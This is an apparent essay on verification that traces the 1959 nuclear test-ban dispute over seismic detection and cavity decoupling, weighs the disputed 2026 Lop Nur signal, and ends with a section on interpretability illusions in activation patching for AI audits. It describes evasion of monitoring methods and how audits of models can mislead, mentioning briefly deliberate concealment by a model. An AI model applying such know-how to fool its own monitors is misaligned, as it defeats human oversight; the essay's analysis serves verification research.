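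The improved system would leave about as many doubtful events at 10 kt as the experts had expected at 5 kt. On these figures, the Nevada data significantly lowered the original system's estimated capability, but more and better instruments could make up much of the loss.

In late February, Killian widened the panel's task to include concealment, after some scientists who had heard Latter's theory pressed for it. The panel prepared a cautious finding for its main report that a suitable chamber could weaken the signal "by a factor of ten or more." In support, Berkner cited a small Hardtack shot, Evans, which had given a signal ten times weaker than another shot of about the same yield, although nobody had tried to muffle it.

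The panel's theoretical factor of 700 was much more alarming, because it meant that a 3.5-megaton bomb could look like a 5-kiloton one. The panel recognized that the size and cost of the hole would make hiding such a large bomb very difficult. Washing out a salt cavity for even a 7-kiloton explosion would take six months to a year and cost $4 million to $7 million. The panel was also puzzled that its theory predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than that from an explosion of the same yield in the open air.

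Jacobson and Stein call the published decoupling factor of ten "grossly misleading" because the panel had heard estimates of 300 and 700. The figure did hide how worried some of the scientists were. But it was sound as a minimum, since factors measured later have ranged from about 10 to 120, and it was the only figure in the discussion that came from an actual explosion.

### The big hole comes to Geneva

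Latter's theory came out of a search for ways to cheat. After the Conference of Experts, Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to find methods of evading the detection system, hoping to persuade the President's Science Advisory Committee that it was unsatisfactory. They thought of exploding a bomb inside a porous container like an eggshell, or an expandable one like a lung, but none of these ideas seemed practical. Shortly before the committee's visit in January 1959, Latter went back to the calculation that Bethe had presented in Geneva. He concluded that it was correct but did not apply to a cavity large enough to keep the surrounding rock elastic.

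Teller's motive was political, so a skeptic could fairly have suspected the result. But Bethe, a leading supporter of a test ban, was among the committee members who heard the theory and immediately accepted its general validity. He had strong reasons to look for a mistake, since finding one would have helped defend both his own earlier conclusion and the treaty.

RAND's paper remained classified until October 1959, and the public could not read it until 22 December. Officials feared that publication would teach the Soviet Union how to evade the system. Jacobson and Stein point out that the secrecy distorted the American debate. Critics who were most worried about cavities had to argue from the Nevada data, and supporters of a ban could not answer the cavity objection because they had never heard it.

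British and American specialists, among them Penney, Bethe, Latter and Romney, privately reviewed the whole problem that September. In the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, they estimated that, with the panel's improvements, the system would identify 260 of the 290 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union equivalent to more than 5 kt, or about 90 percent, the rate the Geneva experts had promised.

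A footnote limited the estimate to explosions that shook the ground as efficiently as the Rainier test. Setting off a bomb in a cavity could weaken its signal enough to take it out of the range where the system worked well. If the cavity weakened the signal from a 15 kt explosion tenfold, the explosion would look like one of 1.5 kt. The improved system would leave unidentified 640 of the 675 earthquakes with signals comparable to explosions of 1 to 2 kt. If the cavity weakened the signal a hundredfold, the explosion would look smaller than any in the table, and the posts might not detect it at all.

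The specialists called this "a new kind of uncertainty." They doubted that anyone could establish within a year whether a large hole was feasible, and thought the question might remain open even after several years' work. The only technical countermeasure they knew of was the network of unmanned stations, but they were careful not to recommend proposing it in Geneva, for fear of undermining the case for manned posts.

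The Soviets finally agreed to a technical meeting in November 1959. Technical Working Group II opened on the 25th, with Fisk and Fedorov again leading the American and Soviet scientists. Its formal purpose was to settle when instrument readings would justify an on-site inspection. The Western scientists also wanted to reassess the Geneva system, but their Soviet colleagues apparently had instructions not to agree to anything that made it look less effective.

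Romney began with the Nevada data. Much of the Soviet reply repeated the complaint about seismographs, but some points were substantial. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The two sides also disagreed about readings from the "shadow zone," roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out and makes them faint. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave these readings out. The Americans averaged them with the others, which lowered the estimated magnitudes of the explosions and so raised the number of earthquakes that might be confused with them.

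About a week later Bethe and Latter presented the theory of the big hole. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned," since the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet representatives had reacted to decoupling with outrage, asking why a country that sincerely wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get around it. After several meetings, the Soviet scientists conceded that the theory was valid but argued that nobody had proved it could work in practice.

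That was a fair position at the time. The British reported that some small TNT explosions in cavities that summer seemed to support the theory, but the Cowboy tests had not yet begun and nobody had tried a nuclear explosion. The scientists had therefore come fairly close to agreeing on the physics, but they still disagreed about how much weight to give a method of evasion that they could not counter but that might prove impractical.

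The two sides also disagreed about which events to inspect. The Soviet scientists wanted to inspect only events with positive signs of an explosion, and the Western scientists replied that no such signs were known. The Soviet side complained that the Western alternative would open most recorded events to inspection.

Neither delegation behaved quite as disinterested scientists would. Fisk said that the Americans had been "as careful and as conservative as we could." Bethe argued that they now knew more about instruments than the experts of 1958 had, but that the experts of a future control commission would know no more than they did. The group could not write a joint assessment, so it issued a record of its proceedings with one annex of agreed technical improvements and separate Soviet, British and American annexes setting out their differing views. Eisenhower's staff described the outcome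 as "a minimum of agreement" in ICAAD's *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1960).

### Did decoupling break the consensus?

The order of events counts against the simplest version of this claim. The negotiators had adopted four treaty articles in their first 28 meetings. At the 29th, Wadsworth introduced the Nevada data, and they adopted no more articles until the 72nd meeting, in March. Decoupling played no part in that public dispute. The Americans had withdrawn their confidence in the performance figures before Latter finished his calculations.

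The experts had also never agreed on what to do about an event that the system could not identify. The West wanted inspections to follow automatically from technical criteria, while the Soviet Union wanted each nuclear power to have a veto. It formally demanded the veto on 30 January 1959, and Jacobson and Stein think it would probably have done so without any new data. Dulles told colleagues that month there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviet Union would agree to the necessary controls. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, he would have preferred to keep the Nevada results quiet and let the talks fail over the veto.

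The Nevada data made this older quarrel much worse. In December 1958 the West had proposed inspecting every unidentified event of 5 kt or more, along with a fifth of the smaller ones. The larger events alone would have required 20 to 100 inspections a year worldwide on the experts' figures, but 1,500 on the Berkner Panel's revised figure. The Soviet government already regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, so it could easily see the new science as a pretext, and Tsarapkin said as much.

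The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had opposed a comprehensive ban from the start, largely because they wanted to keep developing weapons. The new findings gave them better arguments. In January 1959 John McCone, the commission's chairman, urged a ban on atmospheric tests alone, and in April Eisenhower offered this to Khrushchev if he would not accept Western terms for a full ban. Khrushchev refused because testing would continue elsewhere.

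Decoupling did more harm than this chronology suggests, because officials knew about it months before the public did. By the time of Technical Working Group II, most of its Western scientists considered decoupling a much more serious problem than the Nevada data. More seismometers could restore the system's accuracy for tamped explosions, but the only known way to detect explosions in a large cavity was a dense network on Soviet territory. The theory also deepened distrust, since it encouraged each side to think of the other as a determined cheat.

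The negotiations survived the 1959 dispute. Early in 1960 both sides accepted the idea of a treaty that would initially ban only the larger underground tests, and they still disagreed mostly about inspections and a moratorium on the smaller ones. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which badly damaged the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the conference ended without agreement in January 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev were still bargaining over a full ban in the winter of 1962–63, when Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept two or three.

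The Nevada data probably ended the agreement on how well the detection system would perform, and decoupling then made that agreement much harder to restore. Neither by itself explains why there was no comprehensive treaty. Powerful groups in both governments also wanted to keep testing, and the National Security Archive (2003) attributes both the end of the moratorium and the form of the 1963 treaty to their pressure.

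### How the numbers turned out

Romney had told the Senate that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could not be distinguished from a 5 kt explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was approximately zero. Richards and Zavales, who make this comparison, trace the error to several of his assumptions. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year worldwide, but the later figure was 7,500. He also thought a network like the Geneva system could work reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but the later estimate was 3 to 3.5.

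His formula for converting yield to magnitude came from Nevada, and it was badly wrong for the Soviet Union. It gives a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. The formula that seismologists later derived for the main Soviet test site gives almost 5.0, a signal about four times as strong. Fewer earthquakes are that large, and their signals are easier to study.

The greatest improvement was a new way to tell explosions from earthquakes. First motion turned out to be very unreliable, as the Nevada analysts had suspected, but in the early 1960s seismologists found that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose P-waves are equally strong. One explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude would have had one of about 6.1. By 1983 Lynn Sykes and his colleagues could show that depth or location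 alone identified 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes. Comparing surface waves with P-waves identified the rest.

The Berkner Panel had seen the promise of surface waves in January 1959, and its estimate of 25 percent proved conservative. The experts had chosen a poor test for earthquakes and a network that could have supported a much better one. Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva system could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, when American officials at the time wanted magnitude 4. They infer this from modern networks, which have better instruments and decades of experience behind them, so they are judging what the system could have become, not how it would have performed in 1960.

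Better measurement could settle the Nevada dispute because it was about how accurate the method was. Earthquakes do not change in response to the network that records them, so as seismologists gathered more records, they could revise their estimates of the method's error rates up or down and work out how many stations or inspections they needed. Such a correction can make an agreed method more expensive or less sensitive, but the parties still have a number to negotiate over.

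Latter proposed an evasion theory, an argument showing how a violation could escape an agreed detection method. Because a violator chooses where and how to test, the system's record with ordinary earthquakes and tamped explosions gives little idea of how well it would detect an explosion in a cavity. Better instruments help only if they can pick up the weaker signal, and without a suspicious event there is nothing to inspect.

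The later good news about seismology therefore reduced the problem of decoupling without removing it. Even if the Geneva system had worked down to magnitude 3, a tester who found rock like that at the main Soviet site and achieved Sterling's decoupling factor of 70 could still have hidden explosions below about 3 kt. This loophole is far smaller than the one that alarmed officials in 1959, when they imagined a tester hiding explosions of hundreds of kilotons. The tester would also have had to dig the cavity in secret and get the calculations right.

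### A treaty without underground tests

Most of this knowledge came too late for the negotiators. Some early corrections were encouraging. In 1962 American scientists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. But in March 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. A comprehensive treaty seemed unlikely to win the necessary two-thirds of the Senate, even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on a number of inspections.

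On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for an underground moratorium. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans made a last attempt at a full ban and tried to arrange a meeting between Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, and his Soviet counterparts. The Soviets said their seismologists were all away or otherwise unavailable.

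The negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. It had five short articles and no provision for control posts, inspections or an international control organization, because each country expected to detect violations with its own equipment. It allowed underground explosions as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The American military chiefs made a vigorous underground testing program a condition of their support, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

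## What it takes to defeat an agreed method

Opponents of an underground test ban could draw a simple argument from the dispute of 1959:

1. The Geneva system can police a ban only if a secret explosion shakes the ground about as strongly as Rainier did.
2. An explosion in a large cavity shakes the ground far less.
3. So the Geneva system cannot support a ban.

Both premises were roughly true, and by the end of 1959 even the Soviet scientists accepted the theory behind the second. But the conclusion does not follow, because the premises only describe what a cavity does to a seismic wave. To benefit from a secret test, a government would also have to find suitable rock, dig the hole without being detected, predict how well it would work, and learn enough from the explosion to justify the risk of exposure.

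The same gap can open whenever somebody finds a way around an agreed method. Closing it means answering five questions:

- Is the evasion possible in principle?
- Has anyone demonstrated it?
- Does it work at a scale that matters?
- Can the evader rely on it without a trial?
- Does it leave no other trace?

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the method has failed. A firm no to any of them means it still has some value. The answers usually depend on the size of the violation, so an evasion can defeat a method for small violations but not for large ones.

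In 1959 it was clear only that a nuclear test could be hidden, not how large a hidden test could be. American officials who feared hidden tests of hundreds of kilotons were guessing.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had much better evidence when it reviewed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2012. The treaty, which the five main nuclear powers signed in 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

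### How large a test could a state hide?

The 1966 Sterling test demonstrated decoupling, but only for a 0.38 kt explosion. Even explosions that small have some military value. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the 2012 review judged that tests below 100 tons could help a country make its weapons safer and develop simple fission devices. The review also judged that tests between 100 tons and 1 kt could help it improve its designs for compressing nuclear fuel.

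The review's seismologists reported general agreement that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt, a much lower ceiling on hidden tests than Latter's 100 kt. For yields of 1 to 10 kt, they judged it "not credible" that the countries of concern to the United States could achieve decoupling factors of 50 to 100, and they thought existing networks would probably detect an attempt.

Many of the practical obstacles to decoupling concern the digging. Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt takes a spherical cavity about 73 meters across, at a depth of about 900 meters. The cheapest way to make one is to pump in fresh water and pump out brine, which takes about seven cubic meters of water for each cubic meter of salt. This cavity would need about 1.4 million cubic meters, and the tester would have to dispose of the brine in secret. The tester would then have to empty the cavity, because an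 explosion in brine would shake the rock strongly. Commercial operators avoid emptying large salt caverns because they may collapse.

Reusing the cavity left by an old nuclear explosion would avoid the digging, but the old explosion must have been 14 to 20 times as large as the new one for the cavity to fully decouple it. All eight Soviet-made cavities that could fully decouple 1 kt or more are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. Seismologists know where the cavities are, and earthquakes are so rare there that any tremor would attract attention.

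Most test sites, including Russia's at Novaya Zemlya and China's at Lop Nur, have no thick salt deposits. A tester there would have to mine a cavity in hard rock, which is more expensive and produces rubble that is harder to hide than brine. Chemical explosions in hard rock have given decoupling factors of only about 20 to 40.

An earlier study had assumed that fully decoupling 1 kt in hard rock would take a cavity 20 meters in radius, and that building a larger one would require engineering skills that few countries have. The 2012 review used a radius of 25 meters for 1 kt, which doubles the volume, so the same engineering difficulties begin at about 0.5 kt. The review concluded that a country anxious to avoid exposure would probably not attempt more than 0.5 kt in hard rock.

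These are expert judgments about cost and risk, not physical limits, so a rich and determined government might accept costs that the reviewers thought prohibitive. But it would do so for a test less than a hundredth the size of those that alarmed officials in 1959.

### Why a cheat cannot simply trust the theory

A tester planning a decoupled explosion is as short of data as the monitors are. A full trial would violate the ban and might expose the program. Computer models were wrong by about a factor of four at Azgir. As far as outsiders know, no country has fired a nuclear device in a salt cavity made by mining or by pumping water.

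Cautious monitors and cautious testers will assume different decoupling factors. The National Research Council thought monitors should allow for a factor as high as 40 in hard rock, while a tester should count on no more than 10 to 20. For a 500-ton explosion, the monitors would prepare for a signal equivalent to 12.5 tons, but the tester would have to plan for one equivalent to 25 to 50 tons. A state might therefore decide against a test that the monitors would have missed.

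The yield is uncertain too, since a country often tests a device because it doesn't know how the device will perform. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe Coulomb-C, a 1957 American safety test that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced an evacuation. An unexpected yield like that would overdrive a cavity built for a much smaller explosion, and the tester would lose much of the decoupling.

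Developing a weapon may also take several tests. If a tester had a 90 percent chance of escaping notice each time, and the tests were independent, the chance of escaping notice in all of five tests would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The tests would not be fully independent, because a cavity that worked once would be more likely to work again, so the risk of being detected at least once is probably lower than the 41 percent this implies.

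Uncertainty about whether a test would be detected deters only a government that cares about being caught. A government can also legally reduce that uncertainty, because the treaty allows chemical explosions. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that the United States set one off underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. A state that wanted to cheat could learn from similar experiments, though it would still have to work out how a nuclear explosion would differ.

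### What else gives a hidden test away

The Geneva system's distant stations would have received only the low frequencies at which decoupling works best. By 2012, seismologists had many more sensitive instruments across Russia, Central Asia, China and the Middle East. In regions where waves travel well, these instruments often record frequencies up to 20 hertz, at which a cavity muffles an explosion much less.

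Detection may not require the high frequencies. A 1 kt explosion muffled by a factor of 70 gives about the same low-frequency signal as a tamped explosion of 15 tons, and the network that monitors compliance with the test-ban treaty can detect 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya. In northeastern China, instruments about 300 km away have picked up chemical explosions of only one or two tons.

Stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 explosion at Azgir, although Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that decoupling hid it from seismologists outside the Soviet Union. According to the National Research Council, news reports soon described the explosion as a decoupled nuclear test.

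Better networks greatly improve detection in the kiloton range, but they help less with identification. Analysts still have to tell a muffled explosion apart from small earthquakes and mine blasts, which are far more common than large ones. Other traces become important for making this distinction.

Radioactive gas is the most telling sign of a decoupled explosion. Such an explosion does not melt the rock around it, so the methods engineers developed to seal in tamped explosions are of little use. Hard rock is full of joints and faults that do not heal afterwards, and instruments can now detect much smaller amounts of xenon and similar gases than they could around 2000. Kitov, who is more impressed by decoupling than the American reviewers were, agrees that gas seeping through cracks would expose a test in hard rock. Salt seals much better, but the test sites at Lop Nur and Novaya Zemlya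 have none.

Satellite radar may also detect ground movement above a cavity, and workers have to haul away the rubble, lay the cables and keep the project secret. A working mine could explain the excavation and some of the tremors. But mines set off large blasts as a series of small ones, so a nuclear explosion would stand out unless it was less than about a tenth the size of the whole blast. The National Research Council estimates that even the largest routine mine blasts could hide only a tamped explosion of 20 to 60 tons. A tester could decouple the explosion as well, but would have to carry out both deceptions in a place whose usual signals seismologists know well.

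### How much certainty is enough?

None of this evidence can rule out a very small test. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a 1985 paper from Livermore, called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms," because no technology can give absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. This is correct if "verifiable" means absolute assurance, since every instrument has a detection limit and the treaty allows no nuclear explosion at all. The 2012 review does not refute the objection, because it leaves room for a hidden test of up to half a kiloton in hard rock.

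But hardly any prohibition could meet that standard. A government deciding whether to join a test ban has to compare what a rival might gain from tests too small to identify with what it could gain from testing openly. Someone who thinks tests of a few hundred tons are very valuable could still reasonably reject the ban. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the United States is determined to test, the powers might agree to allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This would bring the rule closer to what instruments can check, but it would also permit some of what the treaty now forbids.

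Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that technical capability alone cannot determine what counts as "adequate" verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies her argument to AI. Instruments have measurable limits and false alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Seismograph readings could not have settled how many inspections a year Kennedy and Khrushchev should accept.

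Politicians can also use a genuine doubt to block an agreement they dislike for other reasons. An opponent of a test ban could assume ideal rock, a perfect cavity and no leaks, and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while a supporter could dwell on everything that might go wrong for the cheat. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German research institute SWP, lists doubts about verification and concern about the reliability of American weapons among the reasons. A better seismic network could not have won over a senator whose real worry was the weapons' reliability.

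Daley expects a similar contest over limits on AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run (the process of building a model from data) that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Critics could ask what size of undeclared run monitors must be able to catch, how quickly they must catch it, and what happens if a developer splits the run among several sites. If critics demand more access to settle these doubts, the other side has more reason to fear spying and may offer less, which leaves more doubt and can lead critics to ask for still more access.

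Daley accepts that some challenges "will expose real defects," while others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements." More efficient training methods seem to expose a real defect in limits on training compute. Developers who learn to build an equally capable model with less computing can stay under the limit and still produce what it was meant to prevent, even if the records of their computer use are perfect.

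A critic's motives are a poor guide to whether a defect is real. Teller's campaign against the Geneva system, for example, turned up a real flaw. It is more useful to ask how specific the doubt is. If a critic names a yield, a kind of rock and a way of containing the gas, other scientists can check the claim. A critic who responds to each answer by proposing a smaller explosion is asking for absolute assurance. Even then, scientists cannot settle how small a violation has to be before it stops mattering.

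### A disputed signal near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 treaty. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

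The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's monitoring organization, stated the same day that its network had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement to rebut the accusation in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the statement could not settle the matter, because the network can be expected to recognize only signals equivalent to about 500 tons or more, and a muffled explosion of a few hundred tons would produce a signal like that of a far smaller one.

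On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, described the evidence as a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) then disclosed that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that it could not assess their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned them earlier.

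NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found that the signal had strong compressional waves relative to its shear waves, which is typical of explosions. But recordings of earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one station has good data. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The event's size is also uncertain. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons, while its head of seismology told NPR that the magnitude might correspond to tens of tons. A standard formula that the National Research Council uses gives about 20 tons for geologically stable regions and 50 for active ones. All these figures assume a tamped explosion.

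SWP multiplies an estimated yield of 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. It treats this yield as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, since the large yield comes from assuming that someone decoupled the explosion. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from a chemical explosion of a few tons, as the analyst Christopher Wright points out in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

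SWP also interprets the second event as the cavity collapsing after the explosion. That can happen, but the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are almost 60 km apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 km from the test site. If the coordinates were accurate, the two events could not have come from one cavity. However, locations for such weak signals are too uncertain to rule out a collapse.

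The other evidence is no more decisive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They also suggest that Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But the National Research Council found no salt thick enough there, so Sterling's factor of 70 is a poor guide. By March 2026, nobody had announced detecting radioactive gas.

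Kitov searched three days of the treaty network's data for signals resembling those of earlier events, a technique that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 candidate events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with past seismic activity, and their timing suggested that many were mine blasts. An analyst would still have to check them, but they show how many innocent events can surround a small suspicious one.

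If China did hide a test of 200 to 400 tons, it would fall below half a kiloton, the range the 2012 reviewers thought a cautious cheat might attempt in hard rock. It would not contradict their verdict, which covered tests of 1 to 10 kt. Decoupling would have prevented identification but not detection, since the station in Kazakhstan recorded a signal.

If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask for an inspection, and a team could look for a cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. Without an inspection, the best evidence may be in China. Paul Richards, the seismologist who reassessed the Geneva system with Zavales, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have more detailed records from their own large network, which is mostly closed to outsiders.

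## Interpretability illusions: when an audit reads something the model does not use

A state that explodes a bomb in a cavity is trying to defeat the monitors, but an interpretability audit can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat, because the auditors' method can mislead them. An interpretability illusion is a result that appears to show how a model works but does not reflect its actual computation. For instance, auditors might report that they had found where a model represents the honesty of its answers, and that the readings there indicated that the answers were honest. If the model's answers depend on something else, those readings are not evidence that it is honest.

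Interpretability illusions are more like the problem with the Nevada data than like decoupling, because researchers can correct them with better measurement. They can test an interpretability method on networks whose workings they already know and see how often it misleads them. Deliberate concealment by a model or its developer is a separate problem.

### Patching one run into another

A probe shows that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but the model may never use it. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see how the output changes. The standard method is activation patching.

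*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the technique with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris." Researchers run the model on this prompt and save one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in," replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome," the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

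A component can have thousands of activations, and there is good evidence that models often represent a single variable as a weighted combination of many of them. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can patch one direction and leave everything else alone. If a is the list of activations in the run they are changing, a′ is the list from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

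a + [(a′ − a) · v] v

The bracketed term measures how far apart the two runs are along v, and the formula moves a by that amount. Researchers can also have a computer search for the v whose patch best produces the change they want, using a method such as distributed alignment search (DAS).

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the answer in just the right way even if the model does not store the variable there. For a patch to work, the two runs must differ along the direction, and movement along it must affect the output. A direction that the model uses has both properties, but so does a mixture of two unrelated directions that have one each. The mixture combines a "disconnected" direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, with a "dormant" direction, which could change the output but which ordinary inputs never move.

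### A network small enough to check by hand

Their simplest example is a network that takes in a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and adds them up with the weights (0, 2, 1):

output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The network copies its input. The first activation is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second has a weight of 2 but is dormant because it is always zero. The third carries the input to the output.

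Suppose researchers patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. If they patch the third activation, in the direction (0, 0, 1), the activations become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be.

Now suppose they patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. The two runs have activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Along the mixed direction the difference is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

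0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is the same as if the researchers had replaced the stored number, but they did not change the activation that carries it. The difference in the disconnected activation pushed the dormant one up to 2, a value that no input can give it. The patch opened a new route to the output, and someone who saw only the output would think the model already used that route.

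### The effect in a language model

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They gave it sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to," which it should complete with "Mary." Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this. Certain attention heads, components that move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to pick the other name. An MLP layer between them, which processes each word position separately, seemed to contribute very little.

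Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in this MLP layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They measured, as a percentage, how far each patch shifted the model's preference from the right name toward the wrong one. At 0 percent the patch has no effect, at 100 percent the model has no preference on average, and above 100 percent it prefers the wrong name.

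| What they patched | Shift in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "unread part" in the table comes from the shape of the MLP layer, which has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space therefore have no effect on anything later. This unread part is called the null space. If the model uses a direction, removing the null-space part of that direction should make little difference. Removing it eliminated most of the effect of the direction in the MLP layer but hardly any of the effect of the direction in the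 residual stream, where the researchers counted as unread whatever has no effect on the later name-picking heads.

Patching the whole MLP layer also made the model slightly more confident in the right name, although the layer includes the direction that had seemed effective. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which could not reflect anything the layer had learned. They found the same pattern when they patched facts in a larger version of GPT-2, and argued that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer that lies between two communicating components.

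### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the null-space test to (0, 0, 1), the direction everybody agrees is correct in the three-activation network. The output depends only on the activations' component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

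The test therefore seems to reject the right answer. Wu and colleagues concluded that "illusion" is the wrong word. Inputs cause variation in many directions that later components do not use, and a good representation can include some of this variation. They agreed that the effect would be common in MLP layers, but saw it as a fact about network geometry that interpretability methods ought to discover.

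Their arithmetic is correct, but it depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder changes the result completely:

| Direction | Full patch | Null-space part removed | Removed, then rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the correct one | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the suspect one | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

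Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The test still fails, because the suspect direction does better than the correct one without rescaling, and the test cannot tell them apart with it. This network outputs a single number, so there is only one readable direction and every remainder points along it. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 readable dimensions, so the test can at least give different answers for different directions there.

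The suspect patch puts the network into an unnatural state, but this does little to discredit it, because the correct patch gives activations of (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce either. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the suspect direction takes over the role of the correct one if the hidden layer is described with rotated axes. Wu and colleagues make much the same point by observing that x − x + x equals x, so there are two ways to describe how the network copies its input.

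They had stronger objections to the GPT-2 experiments. The patch in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, while they had seen about 85 percent in their own work on another model. They read the low figure as a failure to find anything. They also distrusted the preference measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the measure records a shift of about 50 percent, although the model behaves almost as before. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect this large could together flip the answer.

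In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction that simply forces one particular answer would pass that test.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got nearly the same results, flipping about 70 percent of answers from the residual stream and 4 percent from the MLP layer. The two groups therefore agreed on most of the facts, including that a search can find a direction that steers the output from a part of the model that does little in normal operation, but they disagreed about whether such a direction is a mistake or a discovery.

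The direction is a real finding for auditors who want to know what somebody could make the model do by interfering with its activations, but they would be wrong to treat it as part of how the model reaches its answers in ordinary use. A compliance audit is mainly about ordinary use, so Makelov and colleagues' warning holds even if their label was a poor one.

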